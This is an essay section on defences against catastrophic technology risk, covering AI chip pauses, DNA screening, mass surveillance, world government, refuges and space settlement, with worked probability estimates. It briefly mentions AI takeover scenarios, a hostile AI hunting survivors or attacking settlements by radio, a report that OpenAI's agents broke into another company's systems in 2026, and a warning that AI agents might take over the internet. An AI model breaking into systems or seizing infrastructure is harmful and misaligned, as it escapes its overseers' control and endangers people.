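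Buterin found one objection to his 2023 essay especially compelling. If superintelligent AI is only a few years away, the world may not have time to build all these defences, so it must also slow down the dangerous technology. He responded with two measures that could buy time:

- **Legal liability.** People who use, offer or develop an AI system would pay for the harm it does. Buterin also suggests making the owners of computers or laboratory equipment liable if an AI takes them over and uses them in a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to improve their security.
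- **A hardware pause.** Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. In an emergency, this could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The approval would cover every chip at once, so no government could exempt its own army.

Buterin calls both measures temporary, because a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer did five years earlier. Liability also has little effect on armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

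### Two defences against engineered diseases

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends. Before shipping an order, a company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2002 American scientists showed why these checks matter when they made live poliovirus from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post.

Screening works best if every company does it. Suppose that companies with 80 per cent of the market screen their orders and catch nine out of ten dangerous ones. An attacker who chooses a company at random has a 72 per cent chance of being caught. But an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of them.

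If every company screened equally well, the number of successful attacks would fall by a factor of ten. In the pathogen example, where the number of capable people doubles every five years, this would delay the danger by about 17 years. But attackers might disguise a sequence by redesigning it, or buy a machine and make the DNA themselves. Bostrom suggests letting a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of selling such machines to anyone. That would make attacks harder, but it would also concentrate power in the way Buterin wants to avoid.

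Early detection can help even when an attacker gets past the screening. Suppose that infections double every five days, and that hospitals would notice a new disease after 10,000 infections but sewage tests would reveal it after 100. The sewage tests would give about 33 more days of warning. A simultaneous release in 50 cities would cancel most of this advantage, because it would put the epidemic about 28 days ahead. The warning also helps only if people have masks, filters or vaccines ready to use.

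### Defences that help attackers

Some technologies protect or endanger people depending on who has them. Suppose a country builds a shield that can stop 100 nuclear missiles. The shield would be little use against an enemy that fired 1,000. But if the country struck first and destroyed all but 80 of the enemy's missiles, it could stop the rest, so the shield might make a first strike more tempting. A vaccine protects everyone if everyone can get it, but a state that secretly vaccinated only its own people could release the virus with less risk to itself.

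We therefore need to ask who will have a technology and what else they could do with it, as well as what it does. Air filters are an easy case because they are almost useless for attack. Cheap vaccine production is harder. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that defends political freedom and rapid progress against Bostrom's hypothesis, warns that the same methods could make pathogens easier to produce.

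The essay also argues that governments would often slow down the wrong technologies. If the United Nations banned using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, companies that make fuel for nuclear power would probably obey, while North Korea might not. The ban could delay the peaceful uses more than the dangerous ones. The essay therefore recommends speeding up good technologies instead, because a mistaken subsidy usually does less harm than a mistaken ban.

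It also argues that fast progress would reduce the danger even if nobody could tell the good technologies from the bad. If every lethal technology has an antidote, inventing many things at once makes it more likely that the two will arrive together. This effect is small unless a large share of all possible inventions arrives at the same time. Suppose 1,000 inventions remain, including one lethal technology and its antidote. If inventors make them one at a time in random order, the lethal technology comes first half the time. If they make ten at a time, it still comes first 49.5 per cent of the time.

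Speed helps more if civilisation can survive for a while before it finds the antidote, because faster progress shortens the wait. But this assumes that an antidote exists. If some weapon has none, faster progress only brings that weapon sooner. The essay infers that an antidote exists from the assumption that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe, which is part of what Bostrom doubts.

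### Watching everyone

For a Type 1 vulnerability with no adequate technical defence, Bostrom considers policing that could prevent almost every attack. His example is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs analyse the recordings and alert an official to suspicious activity. The official can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide people's identities until they are needed for an investigation. People and programs also monitor the officials for abuse.

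Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, supplying it to the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. He thinks it might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes.

The system would have to be extremely reliable. If one person in a million wanted to destroy civilisation regardless of the consequences, there would be about 8,000 of them in the world. If each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9 per cent, eight would still succeed. Civilisation could probably survive losing eight cities, but it might not survive even one release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

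It would also affect many innocent people. If the programs wrongly flagged each person once every ten years, officials would face about 2.2 million false alarms a day. Bostrom mentions an alternative in which the state imprisons anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects the public would accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter after attackers had destroyed a few great cities. With 8,000 plotters, the state would imprison 800,000 innocent people.

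Bostrom acknowledges that a dictator could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone else, and people who knew they were always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. Building the system would take years, while a new danger might leave only days to respond, so he considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on.

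One possible safeguard is to require permission from several independent bodies. If each of five bodies independently had a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt, the chance of all five becoming corrupt would be 1 in 100,000. That protection would disappear if one ruler could appoint the members of all five. Bostrom also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic.

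Policing is less suited to the other types of vulnerability. Governments can usually punish polluters afterwards, without watching everyone. More control over citizens may even make a Type 2a vulnerability worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their people very effectively.

### Power over states

Bostrom considers a global institution that could stop states from attacking one another by banning the most dangerous weapons and enforcing the ban. It could order every country to dismantle its nuclear arms and send inspectors to check, or it could keep some of the weapons itself to deter cheating.

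Such an institution might also have to make states police their own citizens. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other countries might force a democracy to give up a constitutional right to privacy.

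To prevent devastation, the institution would only have to settle the most dangerous disputes and ensure that states could stop acts that nearly everyone opposes. But an institution strong enough to disarm every country might be hard to keep within those limits. Bostrom acknowledges that a harmful ideology or special interest could capture a world government and permanently end political progress. Even a dictatorship could meet this standard of safety, since he says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis alone is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to dominate the rest.

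### The protector as the danger

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. States have committed the human actions that have so far come closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed over 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's.

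The essay argues that even a government that sincerely wanted to protect humanity would have dangerous incentives. It would have to stay in power for centuries to keep preventing disasters, so it might crush its opponents and hold back any invention that made other groups rich enough to challenge it. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. Giving an AI access to recordings of nearly everyone and the means to send armed police could itself be a catastrophe. That worry has been easier to take seriously since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026.

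A government that can prevent a disaster may choose not to. The essay notes that many states subsidise fossil fuels when they could tax them. Buterin likewise warns that central authorities can themselves be the source of the danger. He points out that government-funded research may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, although its origin remains disputed, and that the World Health Organization was slow to recognise that the virus spreads through the air.

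Parts of this case are overstated. The essay suggests that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resent a surveillance state, and that executing them could be a catastrophe, but many governments have more opponents than that and do not kill them. The danger of permanent tyranny is harder to dismiss. The Khmer Rouge lost power in 1979 because Vietnam invaded, but a world government would have no neighbour to remove it.

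The annual chance of tyranny would have to be very small for worldwide surveillance to reduce the overall risk. Suppose that technology has a 10 per cent chance of devastating civilisation in the next century, and that surveillance would remove this risk. If the surveillance system had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance over the century would be 18 per cent. At 0.05 per cent a year, it would be 5 per cent.

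Civilisation could recover from devastation as Bostrom defines it, but not from a permanent tyranny. So although the second bargain looks better, someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future might reject even a 5 per cent chance of tyranny. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to say whether worldwide surveillance would be worth the risk.

Narrower controls are much easier to justify. The essay accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking important laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and protecting whistleblowers. If only 10,000 specialists could make a lethal pathogen, the authorities would need to watch about one person in 800,000. These controls would become less effective as more people gained this ability, but they could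 provide time to develop vaccines and other defences.

### Fewer people who want destruction

Ćirković proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by resisting totalitarian rule, which he believes enlarges it. He is concerned about these regimes' supporters as well as their victims, because some supporters come to celebrate death and destruction.

He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance and repression create new attackers, who prompt more surveillance and repression, and he wants governments to help people who are already radicalised. He suspects that extremists who were victims of totalitarianism may be easier to help than others, because their opposition to it often began with sound moral beliefs.

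The evidence for this is mixed. In the 1980s, guards in Egyptian prisons tortured Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. But the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, grew up in democratic Japan. Even in the novel Ćirković uses as his main illustration, one of the two leading conspirators is an American whose radical views come from environmentalism.

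Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, but his estimate covers a wide range of possible technologies. Halving the residual could matter more while few people have the ability to attack. In the pathogen example, halving the share of capable people who want to attack would delay the danger by five years. Reducing repression would also be worthwhile even if it did not affect the risk.

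### Refuges

If prevention fails, refuges could keep some people alive, which might stop a disaster from causing human extinction. They would not prevent devastation as Bostrom defines it, because a billion people could still die.

Isolation can work well against disease. In 1918 American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from the influenza pandemic. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship carrying the disease and lost about a fifth of its population. A modern refuge would have to be isolated before anyone knew about the disease, because an engineered virus might spread for weeks without causing symptoms. Some residents could rotate in and out, with a long quarantine for each new group.

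After a nuclear war, smoke in the atmosphere could ruin harvests for years. At 0.6 kilograms of dry food per person per day, 1,000 people would need about 2,200 tonnes to last a decade, which would fit on a small cargo ship. They would also need seeds, tools and enough practical knowledge to start again. Storing all this would cost much less than building a settlement on another planet, and people could do it within a few years.

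Several refuges would be safer than one, but only if the same danger could not destroy them all. If each of five refuges had a 50 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing all five would be about 3 per cent. But a hostile AI that searched for survivors might find every refuge. Refuges could also make a war more likely if leaders thought that they and their families would survive it.

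### Settlements beyond Earth

Ćirković considers space settlement the strongest protection against almost every existential risk. He adds that settlers could test dangerous technologies far from most of humanity, but accepts that settlement will not happen soon.

Distance would protect a self-sufficient settlement on another planet from an asteroid impact on Earth and from the smoke and fallout of a nuclear war here. It would help against a pandemic too, because the journey to Mars takes more than six months and passengers carrying most diseases would fall ill before they arrived. People on Mars could also survive a physics experiment that turned Earth into strange matter.

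Other dangers could still reach settlers on Mars. A hostile AI could attack the settlement's computers by radio, since a signal takes only 3 to 22 minutes to arrive. Missiles and self-copying machines could also get there. A few hypothetical accidents, such as a change in the structure of empty space that spread at nearly the speed of light, would destroy both planets.

The settlers would also bring Earth's knowledge with them and could destroy themselves. In a sealed habitat, one person might kill everyone by damaging the air supply, so a settlement could need stricter policing than a city on Earth. Space travel also creates new weapons, because engineers who can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it.

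The value of settling other worlds therefore depends on how much of the danger can follow the settlers. Suppose each world has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe per century, and a danger that can follow the settlers destroys every world.

| Share of the danger that can follow | Chance of losing both of two worlds | Chance of losing all of ten worlds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
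| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Four fifths | 8.0% | 8.0% |

If most of the danger comes from hostile AI or war between planets, more settlements add very little safety.

A settlement that depends on Earth for spare parts or medicine would outlive it only for as long as its supplies lasted. Suppose settlers had to import 1,000 essential products at first and halved this number every 20 years. After about 200 years, they would still need to import one product, and the lack of it could kill them.

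Garrett expects self-sufficiency to take many decades or even centuries. If Ord is right that the chance of existential catastrophe is one in six per century, and the rate stays constant, the chance is 9 per cent within 50 years and 31 per cent within 200 years. Some dangers may arrive much sooner. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a group of AI agents might take over the internet in the following 6 to 12 months, which is too little time even to send settlers to Mars and build a farm there.
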